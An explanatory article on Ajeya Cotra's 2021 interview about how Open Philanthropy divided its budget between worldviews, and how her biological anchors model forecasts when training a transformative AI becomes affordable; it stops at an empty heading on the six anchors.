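# Ajeya Cotra's 2021 defence of biological anchors and worldview diversification

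## The interview and the budget decision behind it

Ajeya Cotra researches how fast artificial intelligence will advance and what could go wrong as it does. In January 2021 she was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation guided by effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. That month the 80,000 Hours podcast released a three-hour interview with her as episode 90, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice, and Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. In the interview Cotra explained and defended Open Philanthropy's way of dividing money between rival views of doing good, and her own forecast of when AI would transform the world economy. The forecast is called "biological anchors" because it starts from quantities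 in biology, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up.

The interview was recorded in late 2020, probably in the first days of December. Rob Wiblin, the host, mentions that news about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had broken that Monday. 80,000 Hours later rebroadcast the interview as a "classic episode". Wiblin raises most of the objections, and Cotra volunteers several against her own work.

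Cotra had joined the foundation in July 2016, after earning a degree in electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, where she co-founded an effective altruism group and helped teach a student-run course on the subject. By her account, she was the first researcher Open Philanthropy hired for itself, as it was separating from its parent organisation. According to her biography on the foundation's site, Coefficient Giving's *Ajeya Cotra*, she worked on questions including the social value of an extra home in San Francisco, whether cage-free housing is better for hens, and how to build disagreement about values into a budget.

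### A fortune to spend within two lifetimes

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, an organisation that researches and recommends charities. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana), and became independent in June 2017. In November 2025 it was renamed Coefficient Giving to signal that it now works for other donors too. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that Tuna and Moskovitz had given more than $4 billion through it. It directed over $1 billion in 2025 alone, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

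Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth while they are alive, which turned a philosophical puzzle into a practical one. Cotra said the foundation's planners usually worked with a horizon of 50 or 100 years and, in 2018 and early 2019, were preparing to raise annual giving towards its peak. They had to decide where most of the increase should go.

The candidates were what Open Philanthropy calls worldviews, bundles of moral commitments, factual beliefs and habits of working that together imply a way to spend money on doing good. The deepest split was between longtermism and near-termism. Longtermists at the foundation gave priority to preserving a very large future, chiefly by reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Near-termists did not let the case for that priority dominate, and helped people or animals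 in more familiar ways, such as malaria control or better conditions on farms. Open Philanthropy put substantial money behind several worldviews at once, a policy it calls worldview diversification, and the rules for setting each one's share were a large part of what Cotra had come to discuss.

An estimate of when powerful AI will arrive affects this decision in two ways. Within longtermism, AI competes for money with other dangers, above all engineered pandemics. Work on AI risk is urgent if the technology is close, and has a fair chance of still mattering when it arrives. If the technology is a century off, much of what a funder does now may have no lasting effect, and the problem could, as Wiblin put it, be left to another generation or another philanthropist. The date also affects how much longtermism as a whole should get, though Cotra called this link indirect. The case for giving more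 of this decade's budget to a worldview that prioritises existential risk is stronger if a major source of that risk is due within the funders' lifetimes.

When the foundation spends its money matters as well as how it divides it. Cotra expected the best opportunities for spending on AI risk to fall roughly five to ten years before the technology transformed the world. Before then, funders would know less about what form the problem would take and would find few people to support. Later, so much other money might have arrived that each of the foundation's dollars would do less. If a funder got the date wrong, it could end up saving its money during the years when spending would have done the most.

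A week or so after the episode came out, Cotra took written questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected transformative AI around 2032, wondered whether shifting everyone's forecast from 2050 to 2032 would change much, since people choose what to work on mostly by other criteria. Cotra (2021) replied in *AMA* that many individual careers might stay the same, but that the difference would change Open Philanthropy's priorities. She added that the foundation was running projects that could persuade it to expect transformative AI well before the dates in her report.

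### Karnofsky's ten per cent

The foundation had already relied on a working answer for several years. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, published the reasoning behind its decision to make AI risk a major priority. He was comfortable asserting at least a 10% chance of what he called transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more.

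He acknowledged that readers could check little of this. Surveys of AI researchers supported the figure. In the one he thought most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the median answer for when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs was 2024, and the mean was 2034. But he suspected that respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. He gave most weight to long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, in which they went through recent progress and tried to list the remaining obstacles. Most of these conversations were not recorded. The three advisers were his friends and early in their careers, and he warned that they did not represent the field.

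Karnofsky also looked at estimates of when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain, but set them aside because he thought they had little bearing on what AI would be able to do. Cotra's forecast builds on those estimates. In 2015 and 2016, Amodei and another adviser, Paul Christiano, had been thinking about how to fix them by adding the computation needed to find the right program to run on such a computer.

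Without the 10% estimate, Karnofsky wrote, AI would probably still have been one of the foundation's causes, but a lower priority. Cotra likewise described the estimate as an important part of the case for giving AI a particular share of senior staff's attention. The estimate therefore affected the size of the commitment more than the decision to make one, and when the commitment was about to grow, a figure based on private conversations began to seem poorly supported. In 2018 and 2019 the foundation decided to examine the question for itself and defer less to its advisers. Cotra said this question felt the most urgent of all the factual questions that could change the budget.

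### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky had avoided the more familiar term "artificial general intelligence", usually shortened to AGI, which refers to a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can. He cared about effects on the world, and thought a system might have enormous effects while lacking many human abilities. His transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. To make this easier to judge he listed three things that would very likely qualify:

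- AI that can do everything a human scientist does, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
- AI that can do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people (with 2016 as the baseline);
- a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition directly.

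Cotra wanted something closer to a measurement. Her report counts AI as transformative when it is the main driver of growth and the world economy is growing about ten times as fast as in 2020. She took the 2020 rate to be 2–3% a year. (That was the usual pace of the period; in 2020 itself the pandemic shrank the world economy.)

An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 2.5% growth, doubling takes 28 years, in line with Cotra's "roughly 25–30 years". At 25% it takes 3.1 years, and between 20% and 30% the time falls from 3.8 years to 2.6, so her "two to three years" is slightly low. After ten years, the world would be 28% richer at 2.5% growth and more than nine times as rich at 25%.

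Cotra conceded that the exact threshold was arbitrary. She chose it because plans made on human timescales would matter much less if the economy doubled every two or three years, and because growth that fast would probably speed up further. The definition is demanding, since a brilliant model in a laboratory does not meet it until the economy has visibly accelerated. But her forecast estimates when somebody could afford to train a sufficiently capable model, so it depends on the economic effects following quickly. Cotra assumed they would. She argued that AIs could think faster than people and would need no sleep, and she expected them to make discoveries at a much higher rate once they could do most human tasks.

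Many people who use older terms such as AGI do not expect such effects. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra recalled a panel of about ten people, several of them venture capitalists, at a conference in New York. The moderator asked whether AI able to do everything humans can do would more likely than not exist by 2030, and seven or eight raised their hands. Eight of the ten then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra pressed some of them, they retreated to a much milder idea of AGI. A definition based on growth rates is harder to weaken in this way, and it describes AI's effects, which a budget planner needs to know.

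### A model for other people's numbers

Cotra had expected a fairly simple job of evaluating the arguments that the foundation's advisers had made. She had an internal draft by November 2019, written mainly for herself and Karnofsky. She enjoyed that stage because she could always pick at somebody else's argument. In January 2020 she began a version for publication, gave herself until 9 March, and spent about half of that time worrying about how to frame the model.

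Cotra had trouble with the report's central quantity, the amount of computation needed to train a transformative model. Training a modern AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it, over a great many examples, until it performs well. Researchers count the computation this takes in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Cotra came to see that the number of FLOP required depends on the year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. She therefore estimated the requirement with 2020's methods first and then modelled how it would fall. She thought the delay had made the report stronger.

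Cotra had aimed the report at sceptical academics who needed convincing that very capable AI might come within decades. While she was writing it, in mid-2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that impressed many of those academics, and some began to argue that her dates were too late.

The pressure to produce the right number troubled Cotra. She told Wiblin that a researcher can set out every consideration well and still weigh them badly, and that the weights make a huge difference to the final date. She found it more bearable to see her job as laying out the arguments and building a transparent model, so that the next person could skip the groundwork and put in their own numbers. Wiblin thought that sometimes the best available method is to state what you think without apologising for it.

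Cotra's answers on the forum suggest that a shared model helps resolve some disagreements but not others. Some are about a fact behind one input, such as how quickly chips are getting cheaper, and a critic who has done the research can correct it. A critic can also improve the model's structure, for instance by modelling how income from early AI systems pays for further research, where Cotra had only guessed at future spending. But in her experience most of the large and lasting disagreements come from differing intuitions about how much weight each consideration deserves, and these shift slowly even over long conversations. A published model can show people that they disagree about the weights but can't settle which weights are right, and the forecast dates depend heavily on them.

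Open Philanthropy still needed a number for planning, but few of its staff could provide one. Cotra said that at GiveWell, about ten researchers would argue over a hard judgement, publish each person's figures in a spreadsheet and usually report the median. At Open Philanthropy, three or four people had thought seriously about AI timelines, two of them deeply. She regretted how much the foundation's teams had to defer to one another. The project was meant to replace deference to outside advisers, but the foundation partly came to defer to Cotra instead. Her figure for 2036, 12–15%, was consistent with Karnofsky's estimate of at least 10%.

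Looking back, Cotra also thought she had done a good deal of what she called defensive writing. She knew that machine-learning experts would read the report, and was drawn to material that was true, mathematical and easy to defend, but only loosely relevant. She would write ten sound pages introducing machine-learning theory, or want to spend longer on hardware prices, where she could say things that "didn't sound stupid". Meanwhile the forecast's most important input, the computation that training would take with 2020's methods, was also the vaguest. She said the crux of that input was how long an AI model must act before it gets one useful piece of feedback, a question that no textbook covers. She tried to curb the defensive writing as she went, but the number of pages the report gives a topic is still a poor guide to how much the answer depends on it.

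The order of events matters for reading the interview, because the best-known attack on the forecast came afterwards:

- September 2020: Cotra posts the report, as a draft, on the forum LessWrong.
- January 2021: 80,000 Hours releases the interview.
- December 2021: Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a long critique of the method.
- August 2022: Cotra publishes a revision that brings her dates forward.

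Cotra stayed at the foundation for several more years and led its programme on technical AI safety in 2024. She now works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, she studies the risk that people lose control of advanced AI.

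## Dividing a budget between conflicting views of doing good

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra divided near-termism into two worldviews, for a total of three main worldviews sharing Open Philanthropy's budget. Her account followed an update on the foundation's priorities published by the end of January 2018.

- Longtermists, as she described them, put the far future first because they think it is good to add happy people to the world, and the future could hold vastly more of them than the present.
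- Animal-inclusive near-termists care about animals as well as people. Farm animals are so numerous, live so badly and cost so little to help that most of this worldview's money goes to them.
- Human-centred near-termists set animals aside and look for the cheapest ways to improve human lives.

The foundation's near-termists also cared about future people, and they funded Target Malaria, an ambitious attempt to eradicate the disease, partly for the sake of people not yet born. Cotra compared the longtermists' reasoning to a "train going to crazy town" and said that near-termists get off at least one stop before longtermists do.

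A donor who compares these worldviews by expected value will usually fund only one. Karnofsky gave an example in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). GiveWell's top charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Cage-free campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar, which he converted to one year of hen life for each cent, or 10,000 times as many years per dollar. A donor who values a hen's year at 1% of a human's would still do 100 times as much good by helping hens. If the donor gives that 1% figure only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise counts hens for nothing, helping hens still does ten times as much expected good.

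Longtermism swamps both near-termist views in the same way but by far more, because Cotra put the future at perhaps 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. A much smaller difference would be enough. Suppose a donor is 99% confident in near-termism and gives 1% credence to a view on which each dollar does a million times as much good. The expected good per dollar is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the near-termist grant and 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 for the other. The near-termist grant would do more expected good only if the donor's credence in the other view fell below about one in a million.

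Multiplying only works if both views use the same unit, and Open Philanthropy showed in its update that the choice of unit can reverse the answer. Suppose a donor thinks a hen is equally likely to count for 1% as much as a human or for nothing. Measured in human lives, a hen is worth 0.5% of a human on average, and hens take priority because there are so many of them. If the unit is hen lives instead, a human is worth 100 hens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the average is astronomical and humans take priority. The foundation found the first method more intuitive but had no clear principle for preferring it.

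### Three ways to divide the money

Cotra saw three possible rules and wanted to use a mix of them. One gives everything to the worldview with the most at stake, which on most reasonable calculations is longtermism. Another divides the money in proportion to credence, so the 1% view in the example above gets 1% of the budget. The third uses what the foundation calls fairness agreements.

A fairness agreement works as if each worldview were a person. Each person gets a third of the money before learning anything about the world, and they may make deals with one another. In Wiblin's example, the person who cares about animals and the person who cares only about humans find themselves in a world with no other animals. They would surely have agreed in advance that the animal advocate's money should then go to the person who cares only about humans, and the advocate could have asked in return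 for a larger share in worlds full of suffering animals. Likewise, if the worst existential risk turned out to be an asteroid with a one-in-10-million chance of killing everyone, the longtermist should give up money, presumably because they had traded it for more in dangerous worlds.

Cotra treated the foundation's "outlier opportunities" principle as an easy version of the same idea. Under this principle, if a grant is exceptionally good by one worldview's standards, the other worldviews' budgets should help pay for it. In the foundation's hypothetical example, the best ordinary charities for humans improve one year of life for $500, and hen campaigns achieve the equivalent of improving five human years per dollar. A newly found treatment for a rare disease would improve two million human years for $1 million. At two years per dollar, it is 1,000 times better than the usual human charities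 but 40% as good as the hen campaigns. A strict maximiser would turn it down, but the foundation thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

Cotra raised the main difficulty with fairness agreements. They reward a worldview for finding more need or better opportunities than expected, so the outcome depends on whose expectations are used and when they were formed. For example, the number of animals suffering on factory farms may be higher than one should have predicted at one date but not at another, such as the start of the Industrial Revolution. If the parties had struck their deal when organised philanthropy began in the 1800s, the one concerned with poverty might have wanted more of the money spent in the mid-twentieth century, and the other two might have wanted theirs spent around 2021. Cotra preferred to start from what people at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had expected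 around 2010. If they were later surprised by how cheaply they could help chickens, more money should go to chickens.

Wiblin asked why the opinions of a few staff in 2010 should have this privilege, and Cotra had no principled answer. She suggested that perhaps a quarter of the money should follow fairness agreements, mostly these less principled versions. The method looks better for future decisions, because staff can agree today that longtermism will get more if existential risk proves larger or easier to reduce than they now believe. Nobody then has to reconstruct what staff didn't know in the past. Staff must still decide which worldviews may take part, because someone who thought that helping a single person was a magnificent achievement would always seem to have found outstanding opportunities. Cotra proposed first applying a separate test, which excluded views such as "charity starts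 at home" for not being impartial enough.

At the purest starting point, the beginning of the universe, a longtermist would not yet know the universe's size, and would give up money in small universes to have more in large ones, where there is more to protect. But there may be no limit to how large a universe could be. Suppose the chance of a universe of size 2 is a half, of size 4 a quarter, of size 8 an eighth, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected size (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. This is the St Petersburg paradox, named after a gamble with the same structure. However large our universe turns out to be, the larger ones it might have been account for nearly all of the expected value, so the longtermist would have given up the money in this one.

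Cotra agreed on the Effective Altruism Forum that the argument requires an infinite expected size. If the expected size is finite, the longtermist stops trading at some finite size and may keep the money in a universe like ours. She thought it fair to reduce longtermism's share on these grounds, but not to zero, and gave this version only part of her quarter.

### How big is the future?

Cotra had once been much closer to committing fully to work on existential risk. The case for doing so rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called astronomical waste. Humanity has a good chance of settling space, and a civilisation spread over many stars would be both enormous and very hard to destroy. The argument needs that durability as well as the size. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10% a century for ever, humanity could expect to survive about nine more centuries, and removing this century's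 risk entirely would add only one. Today's work on existential risk can be worth astronomically more than other work only if the danger permanently falls at some point.

Cotra reviewed the literature and interviewed people about whether settling space was feasible, and concluded that a case based on biological humans making the journey was hard to defend. Their ships would have to be huge, would be exposed to dust at high speed, and would need a habitable destination. Nobody at home would profit from paying for them. If people could upload human minds to computers, or build AI capable of settling other planets, small probes might be enough, and one motivated company could send many in case some were lost. Most of the remaining uncertainty was about the software. Wiblin pointed out that even a 50% chance of failure would only halve the expected size of the future, which hardly affects a comparison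 spanning dozens of orders of magnitude.

Two more abstract arguments could make the estimated size of the future much smaller still. The doomsday argument starts from how early we seem to be in human history. In Cotra's version, God flips a coin and creates either 10 numbered boxes or 10 billion, with one person in each. You step out of your box and find that it is number 3. How likely is it that there are only 10 boxes?

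The answer depends on what you should have believed before you saw your number. Under the self-sampling assumption, you start at 50:50 because the coin was fair. You had a 1 in 10 chance of being number 3 in the small world and a 1 in 10 billion chance in the large one, so the odds are now a billion to one in favour of the small world. Applied to humanity, which may have had about 100 billion members so far, this suggests that we will probably die out fairly soon and can do little about it. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for the world with more people in it. You start at a billion to one in favour of the large world, and seeing the number 3 brings you back to 50:50.

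Cotra leaned towards self-indication, but admitted that this was partly because she wanted a normal conclusion. Self-indication also has an awkward consequence. If existing is evidence for more people, you can be certain that the universe is infinite whatever physicists discover, or even that it is full of copies of you having this exact experience. A questioner on the forum replied that infinity might be causing the absurdity in these examples. Cotra broadly agreed that self-indication was the less suspicious assumption, but thought that most of the weirdness would remain in a finite world that was large enough.

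In the simulation argument, the future is enormous, and its inhabitants might use some of their computers to simulate worlds like ours, full of people who believe they live at the dawn of space travel. If the real present has size 1, the future has size *F*, and its inhabitants use a fraction *f* of its resources for such simulations, then everything that looks like the present to the people in it has a total size of 1 + *fF*. The ratio of the future to this enlarged present is *F* / (1 + *fF*), which is less than 1/*f*. If *f* is 0.1%, the future is worth at most 1,000 times the present, however large *F* is.

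Doubting that anyone would run such simulations does little to weaken the argument. Someone who thought the future was 10<sup>40</sup> times as large as the present, but gave simulations on this scale a one-in-10-million chance, would still have to cut the ratio of expected values to at most 10 billion. Cotra thought it very hard to justify a probability low enough for the argument not to matter. Even so, a factor of 1,000 would not make longtermism lose under the all-in rule, since a 1% credence multiplied by 1,000 is still 10. But with a factor that small, the comparison would also depend on how much a dollar can achieve for each cause.

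Cotra drew no firm conclusion and abandoned the project before it was fit to publish. On the forum she called the simulation argument "fishy", though she could not identify a simple flaw. She also did not know what a philanthropist should do if it was correct, since most of any action's effects might then come from changing how the simulators used their computers. She still expected to spend most of her effort on existential risk. But once she had found where she wanted to leave the train, she had more sympathy for people who had left one stop earlier. This explains her change of attitude better than it justifies any particular budget, because discomfort does not show which step in the reasoning is wrong.

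### Practical reasons for spreading the money

Wiblin tended to find the practical reasons for diversifying more persuasive than the philosophical ones. Open Philanthropy wanted to show that careful, impartial, large-scale philanthropy could work. Longtermist grants may produce no visible result in the donors' lifetimes, and their individual effects are hard to identify. If the foundation had made only such grants, it would have had little to learn from and might have made the whole approach look like a failure. Karnofsky also wrote in his original post that a foundation with expertise in several fields can change course when its beliefs change and advise donors with different values.

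Such reasons also led the foundation to reserve money without a strict justification from any worldview. In its 2018 update, it proposed about 10% for "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that doesn't depend on exotic reasoning, partly to guard against self-deception. It also proposed at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and policy work.

Diminishing returns are a weaker reason to split the budget than they seem. Karnofsky guessed that in many causes ten times the money would do only twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and an equal share of the budget does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Spreading the money evenly does 14 units of good, and putting it all into the best one does 10. But Karnofsky limited this argument to worldviews of roughly similar expected value. Cotra pointed out that longtermism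 and near-termism are far from similar in expected value if the future is many orders of magnitude larger than the present. A longtermist with no good grants left would save the money rather than spend it on bed nets. She thought diminishing returns explained why longtermists funded work on both AI and pandemics, but did little to explain why the foundation funded anything besides longtermist work. They might matter when dividing money between the two near-termist views, where the gap is smaller and animal advocates also care about people.

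By the time of the interview, the foundation was moving from three large blocks towards perhaps 10 or 20 smaller buckets. Staff would estimate the good done per dollar in each bucket's own units, then argue about things that are harder to measure, such as how quickly they would see results and how easily they could be fooling themselves. Among longtermist projects, factories that can make vaccines quickly do well on both counts, while bunkers for surviving a catastrophe do badly. Cotra said the foundation was more comfortable with a bucket that did badly on these points if its estimated value was higher. This approach made particular grants easier to discuss, but staff still had to use their judgement to set the weights.

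### Objections to the approach

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has challenged the idea that one may refuse to follow expected value when it favours a very unlikely outcome. Fanaticism, in this literature, is the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is always better than a modest certain benefit, and Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting this view has worse implications than accepting it. Harris's *Summary* of the argument gives the example of a £1,500 donation that could either buy malaria nets, and in all likelihood save a life, or support a project to keep people alive indefinitely as computer simulations. This is probably physically impossible, but success would do so much good that the project has the higher expected value.

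One drawback of rejecting fanaticism is having to refuse trades that look obviously good. Suppose each trade lowers your chance of success by 1% of its current value but makes the prize a thousand times better. After 2,000 trades the chance is about two in a billion, so anyone who rejects fanaticism must refuse at least one of them. Wilkinson also argued that opponents of fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, even events in ancient Egypt. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

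Wilkinson's argument challenges Cotra's decision to stop following a line of reasoning when its next conclusion feels too strange. It challenges the foundation's policy as a whole less, because Wilkinson compared gambles over a single kind of moral value, whereas the foundation doubted that its worldviews shared one. The policy also addresses a problem that doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, since longtermism far outweighs the other worldviews even at credences of 1% or 10%.

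Forum users also complained that Cotra's description made longtermism sound as if it concerned only humans and depended on the total view, the theory that a world is better the more well-being it contains. A person can be a longtermist without accepting that theory, for instance because they want to prevent a permanent dictatorship or vast future suffering. Cotra largely agreed. She replied that the foundation's longtermism included animals and that the total view was only one route to it. Someone unsure of their values, for example, could want humanity to survive and grow wiser so that it could work them out. The 2018 update had already considered human-centred and animal-inclusive versions of longtermism and treated them as nearly the same because both led to similar grants, so accepting the objection would barely change the budget.

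Another forum user asked about non-utilitarian moral views. Cotra answered that most of them treat philanthropy as optional and give little guidance on which causes to choose. She said they influenced the foundation mainly through rules of conduct, such as not misrepresenting its beliefs even to get better results.

Nuño Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argued that fixed yearly budgets waste money by every worldview's standards. Suppose an extra $1 million for human health would do 10 units of good this year and 5 next year, while the same sum for animals would do 5 this year and 10 next year. If the funder moves $1 million from animals to health this year and moves it back next year, each cause ends up 5 units ahead. A funder with fixed budgets misses this gain and, in effect, changes how much it values animals relative to humans each year.

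Open Philanthropy's plans already addressed part of this criticism by allowing money in each bucket to be saved for better years and allowing deals between worldviews. But the foundation also preferred stable budgets, because specialists need to plan and no one person knows enough to compare every grant with every other. Sempere accepted that trading could fix the flaw, but objected that the resulting exchange rates would depend on who bargained hardest. A funder might do better to decide directly how much each kind of good is worth. But Sempere also conceded that methods for estimating the value of longtermist work were very rudimentary, so the foundation lacked the estimates it would need to do this.

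The 2018 update mentioned two other methods from formal theories of moral uncertainty. One, variance normalisation, rescales each view's scores so that they are equally spread out across the available options, then weights them by credence. A view on which there is a million times more value at stake gets no extra weight, because the rescaling divides the million out. Cotra considered fairness agreements closely related to this method. Variance normalisation would still put all the money behind one view, usually the more credible one, if every extra dollar did as much good as the last. Its results also depend on which options are on the list, much as a fairness agreement depends on its starting point.

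Minimax relative concession is a bargaining rule that picks the deal in which the largest concession is as small as possible, measuring each side's concession as a fraction of the most it could have gained. If two views both had steady returns, the rule would divide the money equally between them. If good grants under one view ran out quickly, that view would need less than half the money to achieve the same fraction of its aims. The basic rule doesn't account for how plausible each view is, so a funder would have to add that separately. The foundation considered both methods but adopted neither as its rule.

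### How Coefficient Giving divides its money now

In 2018 the foundation thought it reasonably likely that longtermist causes would get more than half of all available capital. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, no longer frames the choice this way, and its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews that now guide its work: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Science now counts as a worldview, whereas the foundation had previously funded it largely for practical reasons. Cotra had considered something similar in the interview, where she could imagine including economic growth among the worldviews. Work on catastrophic risk now covers extraordinary harm as well as permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a donor can support it without accepting the astronomical waste argument.

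Coefficient Giving generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, which resembles Cotra's proportional rule. Its statement does not include fairness agreements. Its main argument for dividing the money is that the worldviews may have no common scale, which it admits is a controversial position. It also repeats the argument from diminishing returns, but concedes that this argument is weaker when one worldview looks overwhelmingly better than the rest. It does not claim to have a precise formula for balancing worldviews, and it accepts that its giving will not maximise impact by any single standard. Donors can also choose individual funds, and it thinks smaller donors, or those with strong convictions, can reasonably focus on one area.

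## How the biological anchors model produces a date

In the 1980s and 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by treating the brain as a computer. They estimated how many operations it performs each second, then extended the trend in computer prices to find when a machine that fast would be cheap. By Cotra's account, Moravec expected such a machine to cost about $1,000 by roughly 2020. But according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1988 he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he predicted 2040.

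Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Moravec was right that computers as powerful as his estimate of the brain would become affordable around 2020, but nobody knew what program to run on them. Evolution needed a vast number of animal lifetimes to find the human mind, and Moravec left out the computation for that search. Cotra built her model on Christiano and Amodei's idea of including it. Modern AI researchers find a program by training, so the model counts the computation needed for a training run, which makes the forecast date later.

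Cotra also told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in 2021 that the older method had split people into two camps. Some saw that brain-sized computers were already cheap and expected AI any day, while others doubted the current methods and thought AI was about 70 years away. Including the cost of the search gave her a reason to put more probability on the decades in between.

Her test for any year *t* is whether the best-funded AI project could buy enough computation:

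*S*(*t*) / *p*(*t*) ≥ *R* / *A*(*t*)

*S*(*t*) is what the project will spend on computation for one training run, and *p*(*t*) is the price of one FLOP, so *S*(*t*)/*p*(*t*) is the number of FLOP it can buy. *R* is the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and *A*(*t*) is how many times more efficient the methods have become since then. Cotra gave *R* a probability distribution. The chance that training is affordable by a given year is the probability that *R*/*A*(*t*) is no more than the number of FLOP the project can buy.

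A "transformative model" is a single trained model that would transform the economy if people ran many copies of it. Cotra used it as a stand-in for AI progress in general. Several specialised systems might together have the same effect sooner, or a shortage of training data might delay a project that could afford the computation.

### How large the model must be

The forecast assumes, as Rohin Shah set out in the Alignment Newsletter, that a neural network using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative. Cotra relied on her colleague Joe Carlsmith for an estimate of the brain's computation. He concluded that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second would probably be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, with a central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup>.

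Carlsmith bases that central estimate on the number of synapses, the junctions between neurons. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> of them. Each fires about once a second, and he counts each firing as roughly one to ten FLOP. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so activity inside the neurons would dominate the total only if imitating it took an extremely large amount of computation. Cotra expected some people to object that such an impressive organ must be doing more computation somewhere, but Carlsmith had looked into many places where it might be hidden and found most of them implausible.

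Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, ten times as much computation as the brain. She divided the brain's figure by ten because the model wouldn't need every human ability, then multiplied by about 100 because human designs tend to be worse than nature's.

Filan found the second adjustment odd, since engineers are much cleverer than random mutation. Cotra answered that engineers have had far less time. Evolution had billions of years to produce eyes and everything else, whereas a tiny fraction of humanity has worked on cameras for about a century. Eyes are still smaller and sharper and take fewer resources to make, but cameras are catching up.

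Wiblin doubted that such comparisons could produce a number, because a truck can lift far more than his arm, and solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves but can't grow from a seed. Cotra replied that the fair comparisons are those where the same benefit was useful in both engineering and evolution, under similar constraints, usually on energy. Hauling heavy loads over long distances did little for any animal's survival, so she ignored trucks. She also mostly ignored the molecular machinery in cells, which engineers can't come close to matching. This rule removes the worst comparisons, but the factor of ten is still her judgement.

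### How much experience it needs

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Judging by existing networks, Cotra expected a model of this size to have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. A larger network needs more examples to set its parameters. Machine-learning theory suggested that the amount of data needed should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, but experiments at the time pointed to slightly slower growth. Cotra assumed that the data requirement grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as much data (2<sup>0.8</sup>).

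Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, combined these quantities in one formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × 1,700 × *P*<sup>0.8</sup>

*P* is the number of parameters, and 1,700 × *P*<sup>0.8</sup> is the number of data points. *F* is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process what a person can process in one second (three or four words of easy reading, for example). *H*, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is the wait for one useful piece of feedback, measured in subjective seconds.

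The horizon greatly affects the cost of training. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word and got feedback on every prediction. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft, had to finish a game before it got feedback on whether it had won. Partly for this reason, AlphaStar cost about as much to train as GPT-3, despite being about 3,000 times smaller.

Cotra considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible. She thought models trained with frequent feedback could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service and routine programming. But a transformative model would also have to learn unfamiliar jobs or science about as quickly as people do. Standard training is far less efficient than that. AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years, whereas a professional player trains for a few.

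Cotra guessed that researchers would need meta-learning, which means training a model to be good at learning. Evolution selected animals for this ability over whole generations, which typically lasted months or years. Telling which of two AI models is the better learner might take a similar length of experience.

Cotra applied the idea to an easier problem, learning a new video game as quickly as a person does. Assuming a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, she estimated that this would take 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. She wasn't surprised that nobody had paid for it. But the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence for her view, because there would also be no demonstration if meta-learning didn't work.

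Researchers can shorten the horizon by rewarding a step that they expect to help later, much as parents praise a child for doing homework, or by breaking a long chain of reasoning into short pieces. OpenAI's system for the game Dota became strong with a horizon of about two minutes, although games last around 20, because its excellent tactics made up for mediocre strategy. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky suggested that a model that learns to write a good next sentence may be able to write a whole essay. He reported that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious. Some thought that Cotra had overestimated how much computation it would take to learn the important tasks, and Karnofsky agreed.

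### The six anchors

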